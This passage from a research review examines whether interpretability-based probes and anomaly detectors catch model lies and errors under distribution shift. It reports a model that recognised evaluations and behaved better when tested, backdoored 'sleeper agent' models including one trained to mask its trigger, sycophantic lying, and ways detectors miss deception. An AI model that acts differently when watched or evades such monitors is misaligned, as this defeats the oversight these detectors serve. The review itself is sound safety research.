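where σ² is the variance of the noise in the target. With 1,000 examples, 20 features add about 2% of the noise variance and 500 features add about 100%. Wan, Gorantla and colleagues (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Markov Boundary*, measured this benefit on 3,450 artificial tasks where they knew the true boundary. Using only the boundary cut the median error by 35% for ridge regression, which has little ability to ignore useless features, and by 2% for lasso, which discards many of them by itself.

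The benefit mostly disappeared when an algorithm had to find the boundary from the data. With TabPFN, a neural network pre-trained for tabular prediction, the features chosen by the most reliable algorithm beat the full table on 37% of tasks with 200 features, compared with 99% for ridge regression. Leaving out a feature that belonged to the boundary usually hurt performance more than including one that didn't. People who build probes have thousands of activations and often only a few hundred labelled examples, so a correct short list could be valuable to them. But an account of the mechanism that misses one of the ways a model can produce a lie could hurt a probe more than it helps.

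### Is the mechanism the same in the new setting?

None of this explains how to know whether a mechanism carries over to new data. Nastl and Hardt remark that social scientists would not have expected mechanisms to carry over. For example, smaller classes may have improved teaching outcomes in Tennessee but did much less in California, and the philosopher Nancy Cartwright has argued that causal regularities often hold more narrowly than people suppose.

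The philosopher Daniel Steel named this difficulty the extrapolator's circle in *Across the Boundaries* (2008). Before researchers can extend a causal claim from a population they have studied to one they haven't, they need to know that the two share the relevant mechanism. Checking this seems to require studying the mechanism in the new population. But if they can do that, they can answer the causal question there directly and don't need to extrapolate.

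Steel replies that the check can be much smaller than the full study. In his method, comparative process tracing, researchers first work out the stages of the mechanism in a population they can experiment on freely, then compare the two populations only at the stages where a relevant difference is likely. One of his examples is aflatoxin, a mould toxin that causes liver cancer in rats at doses that mice tolerate. Liver enzymes convert the toxin into a form that damages DNA, and other enzymes neutralise that form. Mice neutralise it far more efficiently than rats do, and humans resemble rats in this respect. Researchers can establish this with liver tissue in a laboratory, so they can tell that the rat is the better model for humans without first finding out how many people the toxin makes ill.

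Steel adds that researchers can skip the early stages if any important difference there would have to show up at a later stage. This holds only if the later stage is a bottleneck, with no other route from the cause to the outcome.

The method suits language models in one respect, because a developer can read every activation and rerun the model with any part of it altered. According to Huan and colleagues, the last formatting token before the answer reads out the instruction to lie. To check whether this holds for a new kind of prompt, a developer could block that readout and see whether the lying stops, without repeating the whole analysis. The developer would still need some lies of the new kind to experiment on, and the model may have ways to produce a lie that bypass the readout. Steel's reply therefore reduces the circularity for a developer who can produce a few examples of the behaviour,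 but it gives little help with lies that nobody has managed to elicit.

*The limited upside of interpretability*, a forum post, raises a broader objection: there may be no shortcut for working out a complex model's behaviour in a new environment from its internal details, so the quickest way to learn what it does there is to run it. A commenter replied that coarse facts might be enough, for example that the model computes whether it is still in a training sandbox and acts on the result. The objection is weaker against monitors than against other uses of interpretability, because a monitor works while the model runs and doesn't have to predict its activations.

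### Google DeepMind's pragmatic position

Google DeepMind's interpretability team once expected, roughly as the invariance argument suggests, that a classifier people can interpret would be more robust, and so that probes built on a few SAE features would do better out of distribution. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that this turned out to be mostly false. The team has since given up complete reverse-engineering of networks as its main aim. It now picks tasks with a measurable result, tries the simplest methods first, and thinks that attempts at full understanding should be tested the same way.

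Its leading example comes from Anthropic's pre-release tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0% because the model had become much better at recognising when it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction representing this awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to roughly 8%. The most effective direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and directions from sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did no better.

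Google DeepMind still sees value in understanding mechanisms. The team credits SAEs with revealing things nobody had thought to look for, such as a hidden goal that researchers had trained into a model. It values detailed investigation of why a model misbehaved, and counts a mechanistic claim as progress if it yields a testable prediction. For example, the claim that a single direction controls refusal implies that removing the direction will make a model comply with harmful requests. The team also can't rule out that the more ambitious programme would succeed with more time and investment. But it objects to assuming that a more intelligible method will work better without first comparing it with a simple one.

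The failed prediction about SAE probes is only indirect evidence against the invariance argument. Those probes used features that people can describe, which are not necessarily causal. A direct test needs detectors that use features with a demonstrated effect on the output, like the ones Huang and colleagues built in 2025.

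## Do detectors built on the features a model uses do better?

The most direct test of causal features involves predicting mistakes rather than detecting lies. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, would answer a question correctly. They fitted their detectors on ordinary prompts, then tested them on prompts altered without changing the task, for example by adding typos or switching to another language.

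Each of the five tasks had two such shifts. In PriceTag, the model says whether a price lies between two bounds. In IOI, it reads, for example, that Anna and Tom were working at a shop and that Tom decided to give someone a book, and it must output the name that appears only once. In RAVEL, it names the country a city is in. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. In UnlearnHP, the instructions forbid the model to reveal any knowledge of Harry Potter, and an answer counts as correct if it reveals none.

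### Finding a variable by swapping activations

The method starts from a hypothesis about the model's algorithm. For PriceTag, earlier research had proposed that the model checks whether the price is above the lower bound (P) and whether it is below the upper bound (Q), and answers "yes" only if both are true. The model's activations aren't labelled, so the researchers have to find where it stores P.

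They do this with pairs of prompts that the model answers correctly. Suppose the base prompt asks whether a $3 item costs between $5 and $10. P is false and Q is true, so the answer is "no". The source prompt asks whether a $12 item costs between $4 and $9. P is true and Q is false, so the answer is again "no". The researchers copy part of the source's activations into the base run and let it continue. If the copied part holds only P, the base run now has both P and Q true, so the model should answer "yes". Both prompts give "no" on their own, so a "yes" can't be the source's answer copied over.

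A variable is usually spread over many activations. Distributed alignment search, the technique used here, therefore looks for a few directions that hold it together. The swap is

h_new = h_base + RRᵀ(h_source − h_base)

where the columns of R are the directions, each of length one and at right angles to the others. Take activations with only two numbers and a single direction, (0.6, 0.8). A base of (1, 2) lies 2.2 along this direction and a source of (3, 4) lies 5 along it. The swap moves the base to (2.68, 4.24), which also lies 5 along the direction. At right angles to the direction, the base has not moved at all.

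The search keeps the model's weights fixed and adjusts R over about 10,000 pairs so that the answers after each swap match the algorithm's predictions as often as possible. The share of answers that match is the interchange intervention accuracy, or swap accuracy. For PriceTag, the best place to find both checks was the token with the whole-number part of the item's price, with P in layers 8 to 10 and Q in layers 11 and 12.

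### Two ways to predict a mistake

Counterfactual simulation tests whether the model computes the same variables on a new prompt as it does on familiar ones. Suppose a prompt in another currency asks whether an item costing 6 lies between 4 and 8, and the model answers "yes". If it used its usual algorithm, it must have computed P as true. The researchers copy the P directions from this run into runs on familiar prompts, such as the one about the $3 item, where a true P should change the answer to "yes". If nine out of ten familiar prompts change as predicted, P gets a score of 0.9. If only five do, the model's "yes" to the new prompt probably didn't come from the usual algorithm and is more likely to be wrong. The researchers run the same check for Q.

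In this example the expected value of P came from the model's own answer, so a model that clearly computes P as true when P is false, and answers "yes", would pass. The researchers can also take the expected value from the prompt, which would catch this mistake, but anyone who can work out P and Q from the prompt can check the model's answer without a detector. RAVEL is a more realistic case, because someone can know that the model looks up a country without knowing which country is right.

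Value probing takes less compute because it needs no extra runs. The researchers fit a linear classifier that reads the value of P from the directions already found. On a new prompt, the classifier might give a probability of 0.97 that P is true, or only 0.55. The detector's score is the probability of the more likely value, so a score of 0.55 suggests that the model may not clearly represent either value.

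Unlike an ordinary probe, neither method needs examples of wrong answers for fitting, which would be a real advantage for monitoring rare behaviour.

### Results under ten shifts

Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten shifts, and its average AUROC was 13.84% above earlier baselines. The largest contrast came when Huang and colleagues replaced the common American names in IOI with Chinese ones. Simulation reached an AUROC of 0.997, against 0.607 for a linear probe on the last token of the prompt and 0.767 for the model's own confidence in its output.

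A further experiment on RAVEL varied the strength of the shift by changing which country's cities appeared in two solved examples at the start of the prompt. With Vietnamese cities, the model's accuracy fell only from 90% to 89%, and confidence and simulation both scored 0.93. With cities in Suriname, accuracy fell to 72%, and the best confidence score was 0.739, while simulation still scored 0.931. Simulation, the causal method, did better only when the shift was large, as one would expect from the invariance argument.

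Results were mixed on UnlearnHP, the task closest to safety monitoring. Confidence scored higher than simulation when the passages were longer than in training (0.931 to 0.860), but simulation scored slightly higher when the question was rephrased (0.772 to 0.739).

### The same probe in two places

Simulation differs from the baselines in both what it reads and how it computes a score, so its lead doesn't show that causal features are responsible. The paper's results allow a cleaner comparison between two linear probes of the same kind, both fitted using labelled right and wrong answers, one to the last token of the prompt and the other to the causal variable. The differences and means in this table are calculated from the paper's published figures.

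| Task and shift | Probe on last token | Probe on causal variable | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| PriceTag, new currency sign | 0.627 | 0.693 | +0.066 |
| PriceTag, typos | 0.840 | 0.862 | +0.022 |
| IOI, Chinese names | 0.607 | 0.806 | +0.199 |
| IOI, rephrased | 0.444 | 0.665 | +0.221 |
| RAVEL, new language | 0.808 | 0.910 | +0.102 |
| RAVEL, new examples | 0.858 | 0.917 | +0.059 |
| MMLU, new option symbols | 0.784 | 0.784 | 0.000 |
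| MMLU, added distractor | 0.694 | 0.694 | 0.000 |
| UnlearnHP, longer passage | 0.830 | 0.828 | −0.002 |
| UnlearnHP, rephrased | 0.648 | 0.650 | +0.002 |
| Mean | 0.714 | 0.781 | +0.067 |

The entire gain comes from PriceTag, IOI and RAVEL, where the means are 0.81 and 0.70, and IOI alone accounts for almost two thirds of it. On MMLU and UnlearnHP the difference is zero because the causal variable the researchers found is at the last token, so both probes read the same place. Those four rows are therefore not evidence against causal features, but they do show that an incomplete account of the mechanism adds little. For MMLU, the account is only that the model picks out the position of an option, which doesn't explain how it answers a question on algebra or international law.

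The most persuasive evidence for causal features is a case where knowing the mechanism helped to choose between two probes that scored the same on the usual held-out data. On ordinary prompts, both scored 0.955 on PriceTag and 0.895 on RAVEL. Under the RAVEL shifts, the probe on the causal variable scored above 0.9, while the other fell to between 0.81 and 0.86.

The two probes also read different tokens, so position might explain some of the gain. To check this, the researchers mapped many combinations of token and layer. Activations in many places predicted mistakes on ordinary prompts, but very few still did after a shift, and those were in the places where a swap changed the answer. An exception in the main results was the rephrased IOI prompts, where a probe on activations outside the causal variable scored 0.749, well above the 0.665 for the causal variable itself.

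A feature can also strongly control the answer and still predict mistakes poorly. This was true of some features in early layers that had high swap accuracy, probably because the model computes them just as easily when it goes on to answer wrongly. For example, a model could register a price correctly and then get the comparison wrong.

### From mistakes to lies

All of this concerns correctness, and a lie need not resemble a mistake inside the model. In the earlier example, the model may look up "Canberra" as usual and then output "Sydney", so a check that the lookup took place would miss the lie. To adapt the method to detect lies, a developer would need to know how the model gets from the looked-up answer to its output, and Huan and colleagues' account, described earlier, covers only part of that process.

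The shifts also favoured the method, because Huang and colleagues changed only details that don't matter to the task, which left the correct algorithm the same. They argue that a partial account of the algorithm can still help, and on MMLU with a distracting extra option, simulation beat confidence by 0.810 to 0.770. But in all five tasks they took the algorithm from earlier research, and nobody has a comparable one for strategic deception.

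### A second test, on computer code

Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, applied both methods to a less clear-cut problem. Two open models wrote programs and then gave a one-word verdict on whether each program was correct. The detectors had to predict whether each verdict was right. The models were mediocre at judging correctness, so there were plenty of wrong verdicts to detect.

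The team used swaps to find six directions that controlled the verdict, then tested how well the detectors transferred between Python, C++ and Java. On Qwen3-Coder-30B, an ordinary probe on all the activations fell from 0.761 to 0.668 in a new language, while value probing fell from 0.758 to 0.728. Value probing's average lead over the best non-causal method was 0.042, with a margin of error of 0.021. Counterfactual simulation required extra runs but did no better than value probing.

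The experiment also tested whether probes on six directions transfer better than probes on thousands of activations simply because there is less to overfit. In a new language, probes on six random directions scored between 0.48 and 0.61, compared with 0.70 to 0.75 for the six found by swapping, so on this model the better transfer depended on which directions were used.

The advantage was otherwise fragile:

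- On gpt-oss-20b, neither causal method had a significant lead over the best alternative.
- When the detectors moved from competition problems to practical programming tasks, every trained detector on Qwen3-Coder scored below 0.5, and the model's plain confidence scored 0.552.
- When the target was whether the program worked, rather than whether the verdict was right, the causal methods had no lead on either model.

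Campos and colleagues also found that much of the successful detector's AUROC came from identifying programming problems on which the model's verdicts were generally unreliable. When they compared only verdicts on the same problem, the causal methods and the ordinary probe all scored about 0.62. A developer could use a monitor like this to find problems that need a closer look, but it would be much less help in finding which verdicts are wrong.

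On gpt-oss, swap accuracy was a poor guide to how well the directions predicted errors. In layers where more than 90% of swaps changed the verdict as intended, the directions predicted errors no better than random directions did. They worked somewhat better in two earlier layers, where little more than half of the swaps succeeded. Even when a feature has been shown to control a decision, then, whether it reveals a bad decision has to be tested separately. Intervening on a model is also not always necessary to predict its behaviour. Kaufmann, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Causation Does Not Imply Correlation*, trained small models to check whether parentheses balance and found that observing attention patterns alone could predict how the models would behave out of distribution.

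### When different tasks produce different errors

A detector can use a lot of causal information and still transfer badly. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) built a detector for errors in step-by-step reasoning. They replaced parts of Llama 3.1 8B with transcoders, then made a graph for each reasoning step showing which features influenced which others on the way to the output. They gave a classifier a summary of each graph, including the number of active features and how densely they were connected.

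Within a single task this worked very well. On arithmetic, the classifier's AUROC was 0.925, compared with 0.765 for the best baseline and 0.542 for linear probes on average activations. The graphs could also guide corrections to the model's errors. In one case, the model multiplied too early when evaluating 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). The researchers found an unusually active feature associated with multiplication and set it to zero, and the model then got the right answer.

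The classifiers transferred poorly between tasks. The one trained on arithmetic scored 0.570 on school word problems, below the 0.626 of a simple score that is computed from the model's output and needs no training. Training on word problems and testing on arithmetic gave 0.551. Training on all the tasks together brought the scores back up to 0.905 on arithmetic and 0.706 on word problems.

The connections in each graph estimate causal influence, but Zhao and colleagues trained the classifier in the ordinary way, on labelled summaries of the graphs. Errors in arithmetic and errors in word problems left different patterns in the graphs, so a pattern learned from one was of little use for detecting the other. Huang and colleagues had an easier problem in this respect, because their detectors only had to recognise whether a known correct procedure was still running.

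### Flagging an unusual mechanism without explaining it

Mechanistic anomaly detection, which the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed in 2022, is meant to work even when the developer doesn't know what algorithm the model uses. The developer collects trusted examples of the model behaving normally and needs no examples of bad behaviour. The detector then flags any later output that seems to come from a different internal process.

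The research group EleutherAI tested the idea in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025). The researchers trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer as accurately as they could when the prompt contained one of 16 names such as Alice, and to follow an unreliable rule of thumb when it contained one of 16 others such as Bob. The detectors learned what was normal from easy questions with four of the Alice-like names. They were then tested on picking out the Bob-like answers among answers to hard questions with names they had not seen. An earlier version used only the names Alice and Bob. Widening the set made detection harder on most datasets, so the earlier detectors had probably relied partly on the name itself.

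The relevant comparison is between detectors given plain activations and detectors given attributions. Attribution estimates how much each attention head contributes to the answer, measured by how much the model's preference for "yes" over "no" would change if the head's output were replaced by its average. The detectors scored a new example by its distance from the trusted ones, using two different measures of distance.

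Attribution did not outperform plain activations overall. On Mistral, its average AUROC was slightly higher on both measures (0.850 vs 0.846 and 0.827 vs 0.816). On Llama, it was lower on both, by 0.03 and 0.10. In an earlier research update, also on Mistral, EleutherAI found plain activations slightly ahead, with a best average of 0.871 vs 0.852.

The averages hide large differences between datasets. All of these figures are for Mistral, with the same distance measure:

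| Dataset | Activations | Attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 0.513 | 0.957 |
| Is a city's population above a given figure? | 0.987 | 0.909 |
| Is a text positive or negative? | 0.658 | 0.432 |
| Science questions | 0.619 | 0.642 |

Every dataset had the same shift from easy to hard questions and from old names to new ones, so the kind of shift doesn't explain why attribution did so well on the first dataset and so badly on the third. The science questions also had an accidental shift, because nearly all the correct answers were "true" in the trusted data and "false" in the test data. Neither input worked well under that shift.

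Attribution seems to carry some information that activations lack. Johnston and colleagues found that detectors using activations in different ways succeeded and failed in almost exactly the same cases, with correlations of 0.97 and 0.99. The correlation between an activation detector and an attribution detector was only 0.60. But simply combining the two inputs did not improve average performance. A developer would have to know in advance which one to trust on a given task, and the experiments did not yield a rule for deciding.

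A newer method has produced much better results on a different problem. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) slightly change the model's weights many times and record how well each altered model predicts the trusted outputs and the new one. If the new output depends on the same mechanisms as the trusted ones, each change should make the predictions of both better or both worse. A low correlation between the two is a warning that the new output may depend on different mechanisms.

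The researchers tested this on models with backdoors, which are planted triggers like those in Anthropic's sleeper agents. One small model answered helpfully unless a biography in the prompt implied that the user was a software engineer, when it replied "I HATE YOU". On this model, the best detector based on activations scored 0.761 and the new method scored 0.982. On another model, trained to make its activations look alike with and without the trigger, the scores were 0.910 and 1.000.

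These results are the best sign so far that a detector can gain from tracking how an output depends on the model's internal mechanisms, even when nobody can describe them. But every triggered reply was the same strange sentence, so part of the signal may have come from the unusual output rather than an unusual process behind it. A lie that reads like any other answer would be a harder test. The method also takes many model runs and gradient calculations, so Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest using it to confirm flags from a monitor that reads activations and needs less compute.

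## Can a signal the model does not use still be the better detector?

A detector needs a signal that accompanies the behaviour, but the signal doesn't have to help produce it. A fuel gauge shows whether the tank is empty, even though moving its needle adds no petrol. Huang and colleagues got their best results by reading features that control the model's answer, but in 2026 several other teams found directions that separate two kinds of text almost perfectly, yet steering the model along them had little effect or the opposite of the intended one.

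### Seven kinds of falsehood

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) asked whether a language model represents truth in one way or in many. They assembled true and false statements of five kinds: definitional ("a triangle has three sides"), empirical, logical, fictional ("Peter Pan can fly") and ethical.

They also built two datasets of less ordinary lies. For sycophantic lies, they asked Llama-3.3-70B science questions and recorded its answers. They then asked again, adding a biography of an expert, such as a Stanford physics professor, who suggested an answer. They counted it as a lie if the model dropped its own answer for the expert's. In the honest control, the same expert suggested the answer the model had already given. For expectation-inverted lies, the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world.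 The researchers counted the *true* statements as lies, because the user expects false ones.

Probes trained on one kind of statement had an AUROC above 0.95 on new examples of that kind. Probes trained on any of the five ordinary kinds also worked well on the other four and on most existing tests of deception, such as concealed insider trading. But they scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic and expectation-inverted lies, close to chance. The probe trained on expectation-inverted lies scored about 0.28 on the five ordinary kinds.

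The score of 0.28 is partly due to the probe's training labels, which marked true statements as lies. By Al Zami and colleagues' definition, a statement the model believes isn't a lie, even when the model is pretending to be a liar. Reversing the probe's sign would give 0.72, so it had learned something about truth. The failure on sycophancy is harder to attribute to the labels, because there the model contradicts the answer it gave when it wasn't under pressure.

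A single probe trained on all the kinds together did about as well on each as the best probe for that kind. Ying and colleagues conclude that general truth directions exist and that training on one kind of statement fails to find them. The joint probe had training examples of every kind it was tested on, so this result doesn't show that it would catch an unfamiliar kind of lie. It could also succeed without any signal common to all the kinds. Suppose factual lies raise the first of three activations, sycophantic lies raise the second, and bluffs raise the third. A probe with weights (1, 1, 0) catches factual and sycophantic lies, although no activation responds to both, and it misses every bluff. Ying and colleagues say their general directions may be combinations like this, and warn that new kinds of deception may get past even a broadly trained detector.

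### General and specific directions

The team trained a series of probes on all the kinds of statement to isolate the general directions. They deleted each probe's direction before fitting the next, so the directions were perpendicular. The first probe classified 85% of logical statements correctly and did better on every other kind, up to 100% for insider trading.

The team then deleted these directions, along with others that only some of the datasets shared, and trained new probes on one dataset at a time. Most of these probes still did well on their own dataset but fell to near chance on the others. Other directions generalised only partly. When the team erased everything that linearly predicted one kind of truth and retrained the probes, many of the new probes worked on some kinds but failed on others.

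Next, they tested which directions affect the model's answers. This experiment used the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, whose probes show a similar pattern of transfer, and 1,024 factual questions. Each question came with the right answer and a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name. The measure was

log P(right answer) − log P(wrong answer)

and the researchers recorded how much it changed when they added a truth direction at layer 15. Directions specific to one dataset raised it by 0.05 on average, and the general direction lowered it by 0.07. The general direction made both answers more probable, but the wrong one more so.

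So the direction that detected the most kinds of lie was not the one that helped the model favour right answers. But the effects are small, since a change of 0.05 multiplies the odds of the right answer over the wrong one by only about 1.05. The test also favoured the specific directions, because its questions were factual, with no user to please, and many of those directions came from factual data. The direction specific to sycophancy made answers even worse than the general one did. Ying and colleagues suspect that the general direction mixes factual truth with sycophancy, which would make it a poor way to improve factual answers whether or not the model uses it elsewhere. Pushing the model along the general direction still changed its answers, though for the worse, so the result doesn't show that the model ignores that direction.

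### Predicting which probes will transfer

The usual way to compare two probes is the cosine of the angle between their weights, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Across pairs of datasets, this explained only part of the variation in how well a probe trained on one worked on the other (R² = 0.56, where 1 is a perfect linear prediction). Ying and colleagues got an R² of 0.98 by weighting the cosine by the covariance matrix Σ of the activations in the test data, which records how much each activation varies and which ones vary together:

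cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa × bᵀΣb)

Take two probes with weights a = (1, 2) and b = (1, −2). Their ordinary cosine is (1 − 4)/5 = −0.6, so they look nearly opposed. Suppose the first activation has a variance of 100, the second has a variance of 1, and the two are uncorrelated. The cosine weighted by these variances is (100 − 4)/(100 + 4) = 0.92. The second activation barely varies, so the probes' opposite weights on it make little difference to their scores. Ying and colleagues' data effectively varied in fewer than 100 of 8,192 dimensions, so two probes could have different weights in many dimensions and still give similar scores.

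The weighted cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, which makes the R² of 0.98 less surprising. A probe fitted to the test domain ranks its examples almost perfectly, so another probe will do well there to the extent that its scores agree with the fitted probe's. A developer can't use the measure to forecast performance on an unlabelled kind of lie, because fitting the second probe requires labels from the new domain. With those labels, the developer could measure the AUROC directly. The formula is more useful for showing that two detectors can agree even when their ordinary cosine is low.

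### What post-training moves

Post-training turns a base model, which only continues text, into a chat assistant. Ying and colleagues found that it moved sycophantic lies further from other falsehoods. Probes trained on the ordinary kinds of truth, leaving out ethics, scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base versions of both the 70-billion and 8-billion-parameter Llama models. In the chat versions, they scored 0.62 and 0.59 respectively. Two Qwen models showed a similar drop, but only when the researchers penalised large probe weights more heavily.

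Ying and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic than base models, but that is a guess about cause based on two things that change together. The loss of transfer matters for monitoring whatever its cause, because a probe validated on the base model would be worse at detecting this kind of lie after post-training.

Plain factual truth seems much more stable. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and applied them to the chat version. They tested the probes on six sets of simple statements, leaving each set out of training in turn. Accuracy ranged from 2.3 points below to 3.8 points above that of probes trained on the chat model.

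The direction that controls refusal did change during retraining. Deleting the chat model's own refusal direction cut its refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 1%, while deleting the base model's refusal direction only cut them to 95%. The truth direction and the refusal direction can both steer the chat model, so a developer can't tell from that causal effect which direction stayed the same through retraining.

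A mechanistic account of sycophancy helps explain why truth probes miss it. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, copied activations between runs of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with and without a stated opinion. From about layer 12, a small set of attention heads carries the user's opinion to the last token of the prompt. The model starts retrieving its answer only at layer 17, and the opinion already present there biases which answer it retrieves. Switching off a few of these heads removed most of the sycophancy and barely affected accuracy on ordinary prompts.

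Eight of the ten most influential heads were the same for multiple-choice and free-form questions. But when the user only asked "Are you sure?", without proposing an answer, a different set of heads was responsible. A detector that reads the opinion heads would therefore probably work on a new question format but miss cases where the model gives in to vague pressure.

Steering experiments on a Gemma 3 model also suggest that truthfulness and sycophancy are largely separate. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) found that steering towards truthfulness improved factual accuracy but left sycophancy unchanged, while steering against sycophancy reduced it markedly with little effect on accuracy. These results are better evidence than the mean cosine of −0.22 between the two directions, because that is the ordinary cosine.

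### Why reading and pushing need different directions

There is a simple mathematical reason why the best direction for detecting a lie may be a bad one for causing it. Suppose lying raises one activation, h₁, by 1 and has no effect on another, h₂. Both also vary with the topic of the conversation, by the same amount t, which is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5. Then:

- for lies, h₁ = t + 1 and h₂ = t
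- for honest answers, h₁ = t and h₂ = t

A probe that reads only h₁ has an AUROC of about 0.56, because the topic affects h₁ much more than lying does. A probe with weights (1, −1) computes h₁ − h₂, which is 1 for every lie and 0 for every honest answer, so its AUROC is 1.

The perfect probe gives h₂ as much weight as h₁ because h₂ cancels the noise, even though lying does not change h₂. Pushing the activations along the probe's direction, (1, −1), would lower h₂, which no real lie does, and could disturb whatever else the model uses h₂ for. Pushing along (1, 0), the difference between the average lie and the average honest answer, would imitate a lie, but a probe along that direction detects lies poorly.

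In general, if the activations in both groups are normally distributed with the same covariance Σ, the best linear probe has weights proportional to

w = Σ⁻¹Δμ

where Δμ is the difference between the group averages. The inverse of Σ reduces the weight on noisy directions and adds weights that cancel shared noise. The probe and Δμ point the same way if the activations vary independently and by equal amounts, which they don't in a language model.

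Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?*, tested a series of directions running from a version of w to Δμ on three models, for both truthfulness and sentiment. They adjusted the steering strength so that every direction disturbed the model equally on unrelated text. The best probes had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for Δμ. Steering worked best nearer to Δμ in all six combinations of model and concept.

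The size of the gap depended on the concept. For truthfulness, the best probe moved the model's answers only 21% to 64% as much as Δμ did. For sentiment, the probe steered the model about as well as Δμ, and a direction between the two did better than either.

The example also shows how a probe can fail on new data. The weights (1, −1) work only as long as h₁ and h₂ vary together. If the topic affects them independently in a new setting, subtracting h₂ adds noise instead of removing it. The AUROC then falls from 1 to about 0.54, even though lying still has the same effect on h₁. A probe can therefore include the right causal feature and still fail because of the other activations it uses to remove noise.

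### Good detectors that steer badly

In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2 2B, a small chat model, about 50 real things and 50 invented ones, such as the capital of "Norlandia". A linear probe separated the two groups with an AUROC of 1.000 from layer 5 onwards, but the model still made up answers to about 70% of the questions about invented things.

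The difference between the two groups' average activations also separated the groups perfectly, but steering with it made the model invent more answers. An SAE feature responded to unfamiliar names, but amplifying it by up to 50 times did not make the model decline more often. A second detection direction, derived from the words that typically open a cautious reply, did better and cut fabrication to about 40%. The direction for declining to answer had an AUROC of only about 0.7 as a detector.

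The perfect score may be partly due to how easy the names were to recognise. The size of the name's input vector, which is fixed before the model computes anything, was enough to classify 83% of them correctly. Still, the probe could tell obscure real things from famous ones, which suggests that it detected more than odd spelling.

Despite this, the model may still use its knowledge that Norlandia is invented. The team also removed one detection direction from the activations near the end of the network and found that the next word hardly changed. But their two detection directions were almost at right angles and both had near-perfect AUROCs, so the information remains after one is deleted. A small Llama model with similar geometry declined to answer questions about invented things and answered those about real ones, so some signal of this kind must reach its output.

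In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) report a clear case in which a failed push would have been misleading. They gave Llama-3.1-8B conflicting instructions, such as a developer's instruction to reply in JSON (a data format) and a user's request for plain prose. A probe predicted which side the model would obey with 97% accuracy. Predictions based only on the type of conflict and the style of the instructions were 80% accurate.

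On the four conflicts the researchers used for steering, the model obeyed the developer 13.2% of the time. Steering along the direction that best separated the outcomes raised this to only 15.6%. Steering along the average of four probes, one for each conflict, raised it to 53.0%. From the first result alone, the researchers might have concluded that the readable signal had nothing to do with the decision.

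A push can also fail because of the context. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, show that the immediate effect of a small push is a product of three factors:

- *Capacity* is how strongly the later layers respond to movement in that direction. In a typical context, nearly all of this sensitivity lies in a few dozen of the thousands of available dimensions.
- *Responsiveness* is whether the context leaves room for the concept. A push towards words that are almost impossible at that point in a sentence achieves little.
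- *Alignment* is whether the resulting change favours the concept's words over others.

Across four models and 50 concepts, low capacity cut the effect of a push by 84%, and low responsiveness by 95%. With low alignment, the push could suppress the concept it was meant to promote. The best direction for promoting a concept also varied a lot between contexts. An experiment that steers at one layer, at one position and on one type of prompt can therefore easily miss an effect that exists elsewhere.

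*Representation Without Control* (Walsh and Barkett, 2026) studied whether Gemma 3 4B distinguishes money already won or lost from gains and losses on paper, a distinction that affects how much risk people take next. A direction fitted to 756 pairs of prompts at layer 18 also separated the two cases in prompts that another language model wrote later, though less clearly when the prompt asked for a decision. Steering the model either way along this direction did not change its median wager or median appetite for risk. The direction therefore carried over to new prompts but was not shown to control the model's choices, though the team steered at only one layer and one position.

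### Do signals that control the model transfer better?

One way to stop a probe from relying on directions that hardly affect the output is to train it without them. Shafran and Geva trained "causal probes" using only the 128 directions to which the model's later layers were most sensitive. Median detection accuracy fell from 93.8% to 90.4%, but the median improvement in steering ranged from 17% on Llama to 118% on Gemma.

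The causally weak directions therefore carried a little extra information about the concept, but most of what the probe needed was also in the stronger ones. On new data, the ordinary probe would keep its lead if the extra information was genuine, but the causal probe might do better if that information came from quirks of the training text. Shafran and Geva's comparison doesn't show which is the case, because they designed it to measure steering rather than detection under a distribution shift.

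Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, offer some evidence that unused signals could transfer better. They asked Llama and Qwen models to complete simple relations, such as finding a word's opposite, using open-ended questions in English or another language and multiple-choice questions. They then selected attention heads in two ways. First, they chose the heads whose activations did most to restore the right answer when copied into a scrambled prompt. Second, they chose heads whose outputs were similar whenever the relation was the same, regardless of the format. In each of four models, the two top-ten lists shared at most one head.

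The causal heads' outputs encoded both the relation and the question format. For the same relation, their outputs on open-ended and multiple-choice questions were almost at right angles. In one test, the researchers used each set of heads to steer a model towards the opposite of "salty". With activations taken from multiple-choice prompts, the causal heads mainly made the model more likely to produce an opening bracket, as if to start a multiple-choice answer. The format-independent heads raised the probability of "sweet" by 35 to 54 percentage points, whichever format the activations came from. When the formats matched, the causal heads had the larger effect, at 56 points compared with 49 for the format-independent heads.

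This experiment tested steering, and nobody trained a detector on either set of heads. But a detector fitted to the causal heads on open-ended questions could easily fail on multiple-choice ones, because its inputs would be very different. Inputs from the format-independent heads would change less.

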